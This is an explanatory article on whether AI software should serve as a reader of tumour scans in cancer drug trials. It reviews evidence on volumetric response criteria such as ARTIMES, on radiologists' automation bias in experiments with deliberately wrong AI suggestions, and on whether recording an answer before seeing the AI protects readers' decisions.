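The team ran the lung cancer scans through LesionAgent three times to see how much its answers varied. It gave the same category in all three runs for 26 of the 33 patients. For six patients it was wrong every time. Running the same software twice is a poor substitute for using two readers, because repeating the read would not expose those errors.

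### A gradual route into drug trials

Given this evidence, even enthusiasts tend to propose introducing AI gradually. In the 2026 white paper by Andrews and colleagues, local radiologists would first see AI results after they have read the scan. Next, the software would find, track and measure tumours in central review while a radiologist checks its work. AI would replace one of the two primary readers only after that, with an adjudicator for cases where the human and the software disagree.

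Andrews and colleagues rank software that determines a trial endpoint on its own as riskier than software that supports or confirms a human measurement, a ranking they borrow from medical device regulation. They say clear criteria are critical for deciding when a tool can "graduate" to independent reader, but they do not say how accurate it must be. *Modernizing Tumor Assessment*, Friends of Cancer Research's summary of the plan, says that replacing readers depends on clear regulatory standards and evidence that the tools perform as well as people.

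The order of the steps is debatable. The second step exposes the radiologist to anchoring by showing her measurements during the read, whereas an AI supporting reader does not. A sponsor worried mainly about independence might reasonably skip the second step and test the supporting design first. The white paper does not discuss that design for central review.

The ai.RECIST comparison could supply some of the missing evidence. Friends of Cancer Research has given several developers the same images from a clinical trial. The developers are running their tools on these images, following an agreed statistical plan, to find out how closely the tools agree with one another and with human readers. The project page lists no results so far. According to AgencyIQ, the project will have two phases, with no timetable for either. The first will examine whether AI can feasibly support RECIST measurements.

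Agreement between AI tools matters more if AI acts as a reader than if it only advises. If two products gave different response rates for the same trial, the choice of product would affect the result, and a sponsor who could test several in advance might choose the one with the most favourable results. An earlier Friends of Cancer Research project compared AI tools that assess HER2, a protein used to guide breast cancer treatment. AgencyIQ reports that the project found promise but also a few areas of pronounced variability.

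### Whether RECIST is the right target

Some researchers think that teaching software to imitate RECIST readers wastes its main advantage, which is that it can measure the volume of every visible tumour. RECIST follows only a few diameters because that is all a radiologist has time to measure. Andrews and colleagues argue that a sum over a few targets reflects the average lesion, whereas a patient's survival depends on the most aggressive or resistant one. On this view, an AI reader that agreed perfectly with radiologists about RECIST would still reproduce a flawed measure.

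The strongest evidence comes from pleural mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, for which researchers developed the ARTIMES criteria. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence-assisted volumetric response criteria in pleural mesothelioma* (The Lancet Oncology, 2026) used 10,926 CT scans from 2,080 patients. Radiologists and a lung specialist annotated 1,176 of the scans to train software that outlines the tumour.

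The researchers based their threshold for progression on how tumours grew in patients who were not receiving cancer drugs, and their threshold for response on how much readers' volume measurements differed. Allan reports that a patient has progressed if the volume rises above its lowest value by more than 70 mL, or by more than both 40% and 35 mL, or if a new tumour appears outside the lining of the lung. To count as progression, the volume must therefore exceed 85 mL if its lowest value was 50 mL, and 370 mL if its lowest value was 300 mL, a rise of only 23%.

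The team then applied these rules to 943 patients from eight trials and compared the results with those from modified RECIST, the version adapted for this cancer.

| Measure | ARTIMES | Modified RECIST |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with progression | 635 | 629 |
| Median time to progression | 124 days | 162 days |
| Concordance index for survival (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.83 (95% CI 0.79 to 0.87) | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.80) |
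| Variation in trials' survival effects explained by progression-free survival | 88% (42% to 100%) | 6% (0% to 97%) |

Any rule with a lower threshold detects progression sooner, so earlier detection alone proves little. But ARTIMES found progression in almost the same number of patients and was better at separating those who died early from those who lived longer, which suggests that it detected real growth earlier.

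The contrast between 88% and 6% is less certain than it looks. It compares results across trials rather than patients, and eight trials give few data points. Both confidence intervals are wide, and they overlap from 42% to 97%.

Lu and colleagues cite similar findings for brain metastases. In one group of patients with 185 metastases, volume-based criteria doubled the number of lesions that could be assessed and detected progression a median of 3.3 months earlier. Lu and colleagues describe their own volume analysis of the CROWN trial as exploratory and do not claim that it validates volume as a substitute for overall survival.

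Mesothelioma's crescent shape also makes it an unusually favourable case for measuring volume, which a physician quoted in ecancer's *AI model proves to be a heavyweight in tumour assessment* calls unfeasible for humans. By contrast, the diameter of a round liver metastasis already gives a reader most of the information that volume would. Volume can also mislead, because some tumours grow on immunotherapy before they shrink, a pattern called pseudoprogression. A reader who took even a precise measurement of that growth at face value would draw the wrong conclusion.

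ARTIMES supports changing the criteria more than removing the radiologist. In an editorial that Allan describes, Kevin Blyth of Queen Elizabeth University Hospital stresses that the method is AI assistance, not AI reporting. He considers it reasonable for trials to give a central radiologist the AI's volumes as a first read. This approach combines a radical view of what to measure with a workflow in which the radiologist sees the AI's answer from the start.

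### Validation, new lesions and responsibility

The most common objection is that no one has validated these systems well enough. The systematic review found mostly small, retrospective studies, and LesionAgent's developers state that they have not validated it for clinical use. Even ARTIMES, whose outlines overlapped with the reference by 94% to 95% in internal testing, overlapped by 71% to 80% with fully independent references that people had drawn entirely by hand.

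Supporters can reply that drug companies already hold the material for much larger tests. Completed trials have scans at planned intervals, human reads and survival data, and running software on those scans puts no patient at risk. Andrews and colleagues recommend including trials in which the drug failed, so that the collection is not skewed towards successful trials. They also acknowledge that companies may hesitate to share the scans, because doing so could lead others to question a result that regulators have already accepted.

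New studies need outcomes that distinguish accuracy from agreement. A study in the ISRCTN registry will compare ARTIMES with modified RECIST, but its main outcome is how closely experts agree with one another. A shared AI outline could improve that agreement even if the outline is wrong.

New lesions are a more specific problem and already a common cause of disagreement between human readers. Rokuss and colleagues tested LesionAgent as a fifth reader on 436 lung screening scans that radiologists had already read. It measured nodules of at least 10 mm as accurately as the radiologists and raised half as many false alarms, but it found only 67% of those nodules, compared with 83% for the radiologists.

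If the software reads alone, every new tumour it misses goes unrecorded. If a radiologist also reads the scans and sees the tumour, the two response categories will usually differ and another person will look. A tumour that both miss gets no further check, and this risk is greatest for small, faint lesions that are hard for both to detect. On present figures, these misses are a strong argument against using AI as the sole central reader, but a much weaker one against using it as a supporting reader.

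The remaining objection concerns responsibility. In the supporting design, a named radiologist is responsible for every result. In the replacement design, the adjudicator takes responsibility whenever the software's read prevails. In the sole-reader design, the sponsor would have to answer for a response category that no independent person had checked.

Andrews and colleagues reply that trial endpoints are lower-risk than treatment decisions because researchers can analyse them after a study ends without affecting its patients. This is true of many trials, but some use central reads to confirm progression while patients are still on treatment. A wrong conclusion about a drug also affects everyone who later receives it or goes without it.

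A clear record would make responsibility easier to assign, but current records are not clear enough. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) examined a selection of trial records and found substantial ambiguity about what the AI did, whether it acted before or after people did, and how they supervised it. A protocol that makes AI a reader would have to specify all three.

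For systems built on language models, the protocol would also have to state which run counts. LesionAgent's category changed between runs for 7 of the 33 lung cancer patients, so a sponsor free to repeat the read could choose the result it preferred. The sponsor would also need the same model to remain available for the whole trial, which may last years. Storing an open model on its own computers would solve this problem, but at present it would reduce accuracy. LesionAgent's balanced accuracy on the routine-care scans fell from 95% to 62% with the open model Qwen3.8.

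## Do AI suggestions change what radiologists decide?

Hiding AI output from radiologists takes time and delays useful advice, so it makes sense in a trial only if bad suggestions would change what they decide. Researchers have tested this mostly on mammograms and chest X-rays, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments readers make clear mistakes by following the AI, and in others they make too little use of good advice.

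### Planting errors on purpose

An ordinary comparison of reads with and without AI reveals little about how bad suggestions affect radiologists. Good software may be wrong too rarely for a small study to catch many errors, and its errors often occur on scans that people also find hard. If a radiologist and the software both miss a faint tumour, the radiologist might have missed it without the software too.

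In the seeded-error method, researchers take scans whose correct answers they know, attach a suggestion to each, and make some of the suggestions wrong on purpose so that there are enough errors to study. They usually tell readers that the suggestions come from a real AI system, then count how often readers follow the wrong ones. To measure the harm, they also need the same readers to assess the same scans without AI, so they can calculate the difference between the error rates with and without it.

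In an early demonstration, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the results. Each group's average experience is from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

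| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those mammograms right. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to adopt a category that was too high.

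The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not between reading with and without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, readers would have done worse on them anyway. That could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of the 60-percentage-point fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the system was simulated and that the figures do not transfer directly to practice.

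Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) included the missing comparison in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Their analysis covers five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied sham AI results that marked four cancers as normal and eight healthy chests as abnormal.

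Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers. With the false reassurance they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the results. For the eight healthy chests, the rate of needless follow-up rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The estimates for missed cancers are imprecise, because five readers and four cancers give only 20 readings per session. The 95% confidence interval for the unaided miss rate is 0.4% to 16.0%.

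The researchers also varied what they told the radiologists about record-keeping. When they believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, the radiologists ordered needless follow-up in 86.0% of the seeded cases, compared with 80.5% when they believed the team would delete it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict AI if there is a record of the disagreement. An advisory-only workflow keeps such a record to expose the influence of AI, but keeping it could slightly increase that influence.

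Smaller errors may be harder to spot. In the Milan experiment, the source of the 34% used in earlier calculations, researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. AuntMinnieEurope reports that readers who saw the AI result first followed 36.1% of the altered suggestions, with rates of 41.7% among the least experienced and 30.0% among the most experienced. The experiment included only six radiologists, and half of the mammograms showed cancer, so the team presents the result as evidence that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is in practice.

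### When the software misses a cancer

A planted error may not resemble the mistakes that real software makes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a commercial program, Lunit, and choosing many mammograms on which it had failed. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same mammograms with it. Lunit had marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14. It had also put false marks on 14 mammograms of healthy women and correctly cleared 6.

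For the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recognised) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six.

False marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of those healthy women without AI and 39% with the AI's wrong marks on the screen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. Only two did with AI, although the software had placed three marks on the image.

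The scores beside the marks may explain this. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and the marks on that mammogram scored 35, 35 and 10. A reader who was worried about an area could have taken a score of 35 as reassurance. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, where false alarms did mislead readers, the sham AI labelled the X-ray "Abnormal" and gave no score.

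An eye tracker recorded the readers' fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. When the software had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. When it had raised a false alarm, their fixations were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions made no difference to these measures. The team interprets the results as signs that readers searched less for cancers the software had missed and reviewed its false marks more superficially.

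These changes in gaze are small. Over a 25-second read, the drop from 0.47 to 0.44 amounts to less than one fixation. It could still matter if the lost fixation would have landed on the cancer. But some readers may instead have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, and an average fixation rate cannot show which happened.

An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had more favourable results. Radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers considered a more efficient search. Hall (2025) reports that the study had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that AI improved an overall measure of accuracy by 4% without changing sensitivity or specificity. The two studies are compatible because directing attention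 to marked areas helps if the cancer is there but does harm if it is elsewhere.

The net effect therefore depends on how often the software is wrong. Taib and colleagues chose their cases so that the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Suppose a program in routine use missed 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those fell by the same 32 points. That would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset.

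Other research suggests gains of that size are possible. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, AI feedback improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%.

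Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, also warns against drawing a conclusion from the eye-tracking study alone. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he points to a study published a week later in the same journal. In that study, AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

### Readers who give AI too little weight

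In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not make 227 radiologists more accurate on average at reading chest X-rays, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. If the radiologists had simply deferred to the AI, their average accuracy should have improved. The radiologists gave the probability of each abnormality, with or without an AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

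The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve. By contrast, the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

Gains and losses had cancelled out. AI helped radiologists when it confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent, or when they were unsure themselves. But they did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when they had already been confident that nothing was wrong.

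To explain the pattern, the team modelled how radiologists combine their own view with the AI's. The model uses odds, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined the information perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only the information from the AI that their own view did not already include. In the model that fitted best, *d* was 0.88 but *b* was 0.26.

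Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The AI produces an output that is four times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent. If that evidence is entirely new, the odds should rise to 1 and the probability to 50%. With the estimated weights, she underuses the evidence, and the odds rise only to about 0.42 and the probability to 30%.

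The participants also tended to treat the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. Suppose a radiologist says 20% because of a faint shadow, and the AI's output reflects only that shadow. The output adds no new information, so she should stay at 20%. But she moves to 30% because she counts the shadow twice.

With the same habits, she moved 20 points too little in one case and 10 points too far in the other. The same reader can therefore rely on AI too little in one case and too much in another. The difficulty is telling when the AI's suggestion adds information that the reader doesn't have. Telling radiologists to trust AI more would help with the first patient but hurt with the second.

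The choice of experiment also affects which mistake researchers see. When a suggestion is deliberately wrong, any movement towards it counts as harm, so a seeded-error study cannot show that readers should have trusted good suggestions more. An average over ordinary cases can hide the times when AI misled readers. The two groups of researchers use the term "automation bias" differently. Agarwal and colleagues reserve it for people who give the AI more weight than their own information, whereas most seeded-error researchers apply it whenever a reader follows a wrong suggestion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, warns about both relying too much on AI and rejecting it without good reason.

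Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They estimate that many more cases would suit the aided radiologist if radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement correctly. This supports keeping human and AI reads separate, because radiologists combine the two badly even when they are sceptical of AI. Seeded-error studies suggest a different reason for keeping them separate.

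### Differences between readers

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI made 48% of the radiologists more accurate on average, so the near-zero overall effect combined many individual gains and losses. A separate analysis of the data, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy tended to gain more.

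In some studies that deliberately introduced AI errors, experienced readers were less influenced by them, but the amount of protection varied. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of the brain's arteries. When AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a small effect on the experienced readers. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, incorrect AI suggestions influenced even highly experienced mammography readers.

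How much radiologists differ in their response to AI suggestions also depends on the decision. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT and could revise their answers after seeing the AI output. Differences between radiologists explained about 20% of the variation in whether they changed their estimate of cancer risk, but only about 3% of the variation in whether they changed which nodules they reported.

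A drug trial may rely on a handful of central readers, who may not respond like the average participant in an experiment. Choosing senior radiologists would probably reduce the risk of readers accepting AI suggestions uncritically, but would not remove it. A sponsor could instead test its own readers before the trial begins, using a small set of scans with errors planted in the AI suggestions.

### From mammograms to tumour measurements

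No study appears to have tested readers with deliberately wrong AI suggestions for RECIST categories or tumour measurements. The Radboud study showed readers real AI measurements, without planted errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, takes its controlled evidence from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, so it has the same problem of applying evidence from one kind of work to another.

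Measuring a tumour differs from choosing a BI-RADS category because the reader can move part of the way towards a suggested number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to this task, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. About half of the model's estimates were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors.

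In a statistical model of the experts' final answers, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight is close to the one half assumed in the earlier calculation about tumour measurements. The AI's real influence may be weaker, because a good AI estimate is close to the truth and an expert's second attempt would partly move towards it even if she had never seen it. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

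The experts became more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. But on 67 of 560 occasions, an expert's estimate moved to the AI's side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one type of DNA test. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and turned a right answer into a wrong one 38 times.

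Average accuracy and classification can move in opposite directions because they depend on different cases. Correcting an estimate from 90% to 70% improves average accuracy a lot but leaves the image on the same side of the threshold. Moving from 26% to 24% changes the classification but barely affects the average. Some of the 67 switches would probably have happened without AI, since people who repeat a difficult estimate rarely give the same number.

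RECIST has the same feature. In the worked example, progression begins at 60 mm. Working alone, the radiologist would have measured 59 mm, but the software suggests 62 mm. Giving the suggestion any weight above one third changes the category. At a weight of 0.44, she records 60.3 mm, which is progressive disease. At 0.30, which Rosbach and colleagues cite as typical for advice in general, she records 59.9 mm, which is still partial response.

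If a patient's sum is far from any threshold, the same pull would not change the response category at that scan, but it could still distort the nadir.

Time pressure could increase the pull of AI suggestions. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. When an expert followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one, the average error was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues note that a countdown is not the same as a heavy workload, so the effect could differ for a radiologist with a long queue of scans.

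A RECIST reader also has the patient's earlier scans. Agarwal and colleagues chose patients without earlier X-rays, and Bernstein and colleagues gave their radiologists no patient history. Earlier scans should make large errors easier to catch. If the software reports 12 mm for a tumour that measured 31 mm eight weeks earlier, the radiologist has reason to check whether the software measured the right lesion.

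When an error is small, earlier measurements may falsely reassure the radiologist. Suppose the software includes the same blood vessel in its outline at every visit, and the radiologist accepts its measurement of 31 mm at one scan. When it suggests 32 mm at the next, the earlier figure seems to confirm the new one, although both contain the same mistake. The radiologist would then be counting shared evidence twice, as the participants did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

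The mammography results apply most directly to detecting new lesions, where the reader also has to search a large area for something the software may have missed. The risk of overlooking a lesion is clearest when the software is meant to search the whole scan. A program that measures only the target lesions doesn't assess the rest of the scan, but its outlines might still draw the reader's attention away from other organs.

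AI can also prompt readers to report more disease. In the lung nodule study, radiologists changed the nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, adding nodules in 23 of them. They changed their follow-up advice in only 12 assessments. The additions may have been correct, because the study did not plant errors among the AI's suggestions. Under RECIST, however, a single added nodule can establish progression.

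There is less evidence about the oncologists who act on a read. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked radiation oncology specialists and trainees to choose a dose for the rest of a patient's treatment, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise their choice. The participants changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer, mostly towards the AI recommendation. For lung cancer, the share of decisions each participant changed ranged from 0% to 100%.

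The study used real AI recommendations, not deliberately wrong ones, and had no established correct dose for each patient. It therefore shows that AI can influence cancer doctors but not how often it misleads them. No experiment seems to have tested deliberately wrong suggestions on tumour boards, where one specialist might challenge a bad suggestion or the whole group might accept it.

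## Does deciding before seeing the AI protect the decision?

An advisory-only workflow is based on the assumption that radiologists are harder to sway once they have recorded an answer. Two experiments seem to conflict on this. In one, readers who answered first hardly ever changed their minds, even when the AI was right. In the other, bad advice misled readers about as often when they answered first as when they saw it from the start.

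### Readers who kept their first answers

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before revealing the output, and could then revise them. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and a red triangle flagged any that scored 60% or more.

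Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% among those who gave their own answer first. Almost all of the difference came from findings that need no urgent care, where the figures were 76% and 65%. For critical findings they were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists looked more carefully when a mistake could do more harm.

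Comparing findings that scored just below and just above 60% helps isolate the triangle's effect. A finding that scores 58% should look much like one that scores 62%, but only the second gets a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered before seeing the AI, it rose from 25% to 40%. This second group had made nearly all of its decisions before any triangle appeared, so its 15-point rise mostly reflects real differences between the findings. The first group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a rough estimate of the triangle's influence.

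The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing it. In 47 of these changes they added a finding the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one it had not flagged. When they and the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time.

In doing so, they rejected a lot of good advice. The AI was right about 94% of findings and these radiologists about 90%, and their final answers differed from the AI's on 11%. Each finding is either present or absent, so one side must be right in every disagreement. Disagreements where the AI was right must therefore make up about 7.5% of all findings, and those where the radiologists were right about 3.5%, a ratio of roughly two to one. "Right" here means matching the majority of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the team had deliberately chosen X-rays on which those experts often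 disagreed.

Answering before seeing the AI gave little visible protection against its errors. For the findings on which experts were most likely to agree, when the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw it at once were right 62% of the time and those who had answered first were right 66% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. When the AI was right, the figures were 96% and 94%.

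The 66% also means that radiologists who had barely used the AI misjudged about a third of the findings that it got wrong, and they must have made most of those mistakes without its influence.

Radiologists agreed with each other more when they saw the AI's output immediately than when they answered first (kappa 0.55 compared with 0.49). They were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged (22% of cases, compared with 9% among those who answered first). These estimates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. A drug trial doesn't have to rely on radiologists to ask, because its software can send disagreements with the AI to an adjudicator automatically.

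Requiring radiologists to answer before seeing the AI's suggestions did not noticeably slow them down. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray, although the fastest radiologist took little more than a minute and the slowest more than six. But those who answered first found the AI useful for only 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that revising a finished assessment takes mental effort, so people tend not to do it.

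### A partial loss of benefit in breast ultrasound

An earlier experiment also found that readers gained less from AI after committing to an answer. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three breast radiologists judged how likely 500 breast lesions were to be cancer. They scored each lesion first without AI, then again after seeing the AI's assessment. At least four weeks later, they scored 450 of the lesions with the AI's assessment visible from the start.

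The table gives the area under the curve, a measure of how well scores separate cancers from harmless lesions. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AI alone reached 0.865.

| Radiologist | Alone | Scored first, then saw AI | Saw AI at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

On average, radiologists closed 28% of the gap between themselves and the software when they saw the AI's output after deciding on their own, and 58% when they saw it from the start. Only the improvements from seeing it from the start were statistically significant.

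When the AI was visible from the start, any two radiologists also agreed with each other more closely than any one of them, working without the AI, agreed with their own scores from weeks earlier. In this case accuracy rose along with agreement, as one would expect when the software is better than the people using it.

The order of the sessions weakens the comparison. All three radiologists saw the AI's output from the start only in the later session, after they had already scored the same lesions twice, so some of the extra improvement may have come from familiarity. The lead author also worked for the company that sells the software. Still, the result was in the same direction as the veterinary study's, with a smaller loss.

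### Readers who gave up correct answers

The Milan experiment produced a more worrying result. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart, first without AI, then with it, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. Each suggestion appeared either before the radiologist had decided or after an initial read.

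AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiologists followed 65 of 180 altered, incorrect AI suggestions (36.1%) when they saw them before deciding. When they decided first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). Deciding first made little difference at any level of experience, with the rate falling from 41.7% to 38.3% in the least experienced pair and from 30.0% to 28.3% in the most experienced pair.

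Six radiologists each read 60 altered mammograms, giving 360 readings, which matches the two groups of 180 combined. Each radiologist therefore probably saw the AI first on half of the altered mammograms and second on the other half. If so, the two rates come from different mammograms, and one half may have been harder.

A difference of four readings is also weak evidence about whether the order matters. If all the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 points in favour of showing the AI first to about 12 points in favour of deciding first. The real uncertainty is greater, because the same six people supplied all the readings. Even if deciding first prevented a third of these errors, an experiment of this size could miss the effect.

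The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The figure for radiologists who saw the AI's answer first includes some who would have chosen the same wrong category without it, whereas the figure for those who saw it second counts only people who had been right and then changed their minds. AuntMinnieEurope gives no error rate for radiologists reading the altered mammograms without AI and does not mention any correction for it.

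Suppose that, without AI, the radiologists would have chosen the same wrong category as the altered suggestion in 10% of cases. The AI would then account for only about 26 of the 36 percentage points when it came first. When it came second, the radiologists would have started with that category in 10% of cases and switched to it in another 34%, ending with it in about 44%. Deciding first would then look worse than seeing the AI from the start. The 10% is invented, but it shows that the two published rates could be similar even if the order made a real difference, in either direction.

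Some revisions might also have happened without the AI, because people sometimes change their minds when they look twice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) raises this problem about 35 radiologists who reviewed the same 50 cases twice, with AI only the second time, so the effect of the AI is mixed with the effect of looking again. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask readers to reconsider some cases without AI.

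### What could explain the difference

Part of the conflict arises because the two studies counted different cases. The veterinary study's 5% is the share of all disagreements with the AI in which a radiologist revised, whether the AI was right or wrong. The Milan study's 33.9% covers only suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. But the veterinary radiologists revised so rarely that the difference in counting alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

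The kind of decision may explain more. A veterinary radiologist who accepted the AI's advice usually had to change a finding from absent to present, or the reverse. In Milan, a radiologist only had to move to the next BI-RADS category, and the boundary between neighbouring categories is often a matter of judgement. It is easier to accept that a lesion is slightly more suspicious than to admit having overlooked it.

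The suggestions also differed in how believable they were. The Milan team chose errors that were large enough to matter but too small to look absurd. In the veterinary study, the AI's overall accuracy was high because it correctly left most absent findings unflagged, but only 52% of the findings it marked with triangles were present according to the reference. Some participants complained that they had spent time searching for things that were not there. They may have stopped taking the triangles seriously, including the correct ones.

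How readers were prompted to revise probably mattered too. The veterinary radiologists had a page of 33 completed answers, all of which would stand if they did nothing, and many spent little time on the AI's output before moving on. The ultrasound radiologists had to score each lesion again after seeing the AI, and their answers changed more. In Milan, the reader had just one category per examination to reconsider. An advisory display that prompts a RECIST reader to confirm or amend her sum will probably produce more revisions, both good and bad, than one she can simply close.

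Barinov and colleagues distinguish finding a lesion from judging one. In most earlier studies of software that marks suspicious areas, the timing of the marks made little difference. Their explanation is that a reader who is searching can add the software's marks to her own list at any point, whereas a reader who has already judged a lesion has to change her mind to accept a different suggestion. The veterinary study doesn't fit this neatly, because its radiologists were looking for findings and still rejected most of the AI's additions.

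In RECIST, measuring target lesions looks more like the Milan task. A radiologist who has recorded 59 mm and sees a suggestion of 62 mm can move towards it without admitting a serious mistake. Looking for new tumours is more like the veterinary task. A radiologist who has already decided that the liver contains nothing new may be too quick to dismiss a correct mark from the AI.

None of these three experiments involved tumour measurements or a series of scans. *Computerized Decision Support for Bladder Cancer Treatment Response Assessment in CT Urography* is closer in subject. Seventeen observers judged how 157 bladder cancers had responded to chemotherapy, and their average performance improved with AI support. But the study mainly compared reads with and without the software, so the improvement does not show whether people should see its output before or after deciding.

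### The first answer as a record

When a radiologist decides before seeing the AI's suggestion, the trial has her original answer, even if her final answer is just as vulnerable to the AI's influence. In Milan, when the radiologists decided first, they gave up 61 correct answers after seeing the AI's suggestions. A locked read would keep all 61 on record for an adjudicator or statistician to use. When the AI came first, the radiologists followed 65 wrong suggestions without first recording their own answers in that session. The researchers could still compare those answers with the same radiologists' unaided reads from the first session, but a trial that showed AI output from the start would have no such reads.

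It therefore matters whether "the decision" means the locked read or the amended one. If a trial calculates its main result from locked reads, a radiologist's later change from 59 mm to 61 mm does not affect it. If the trial uses amended reads, the result depends on how often radiologists accept bad advice, and experiments have given conflicting results on that. The Milan team suggests an unaided first read with written documentation, even though the order made little difference to the radiologists' errors.

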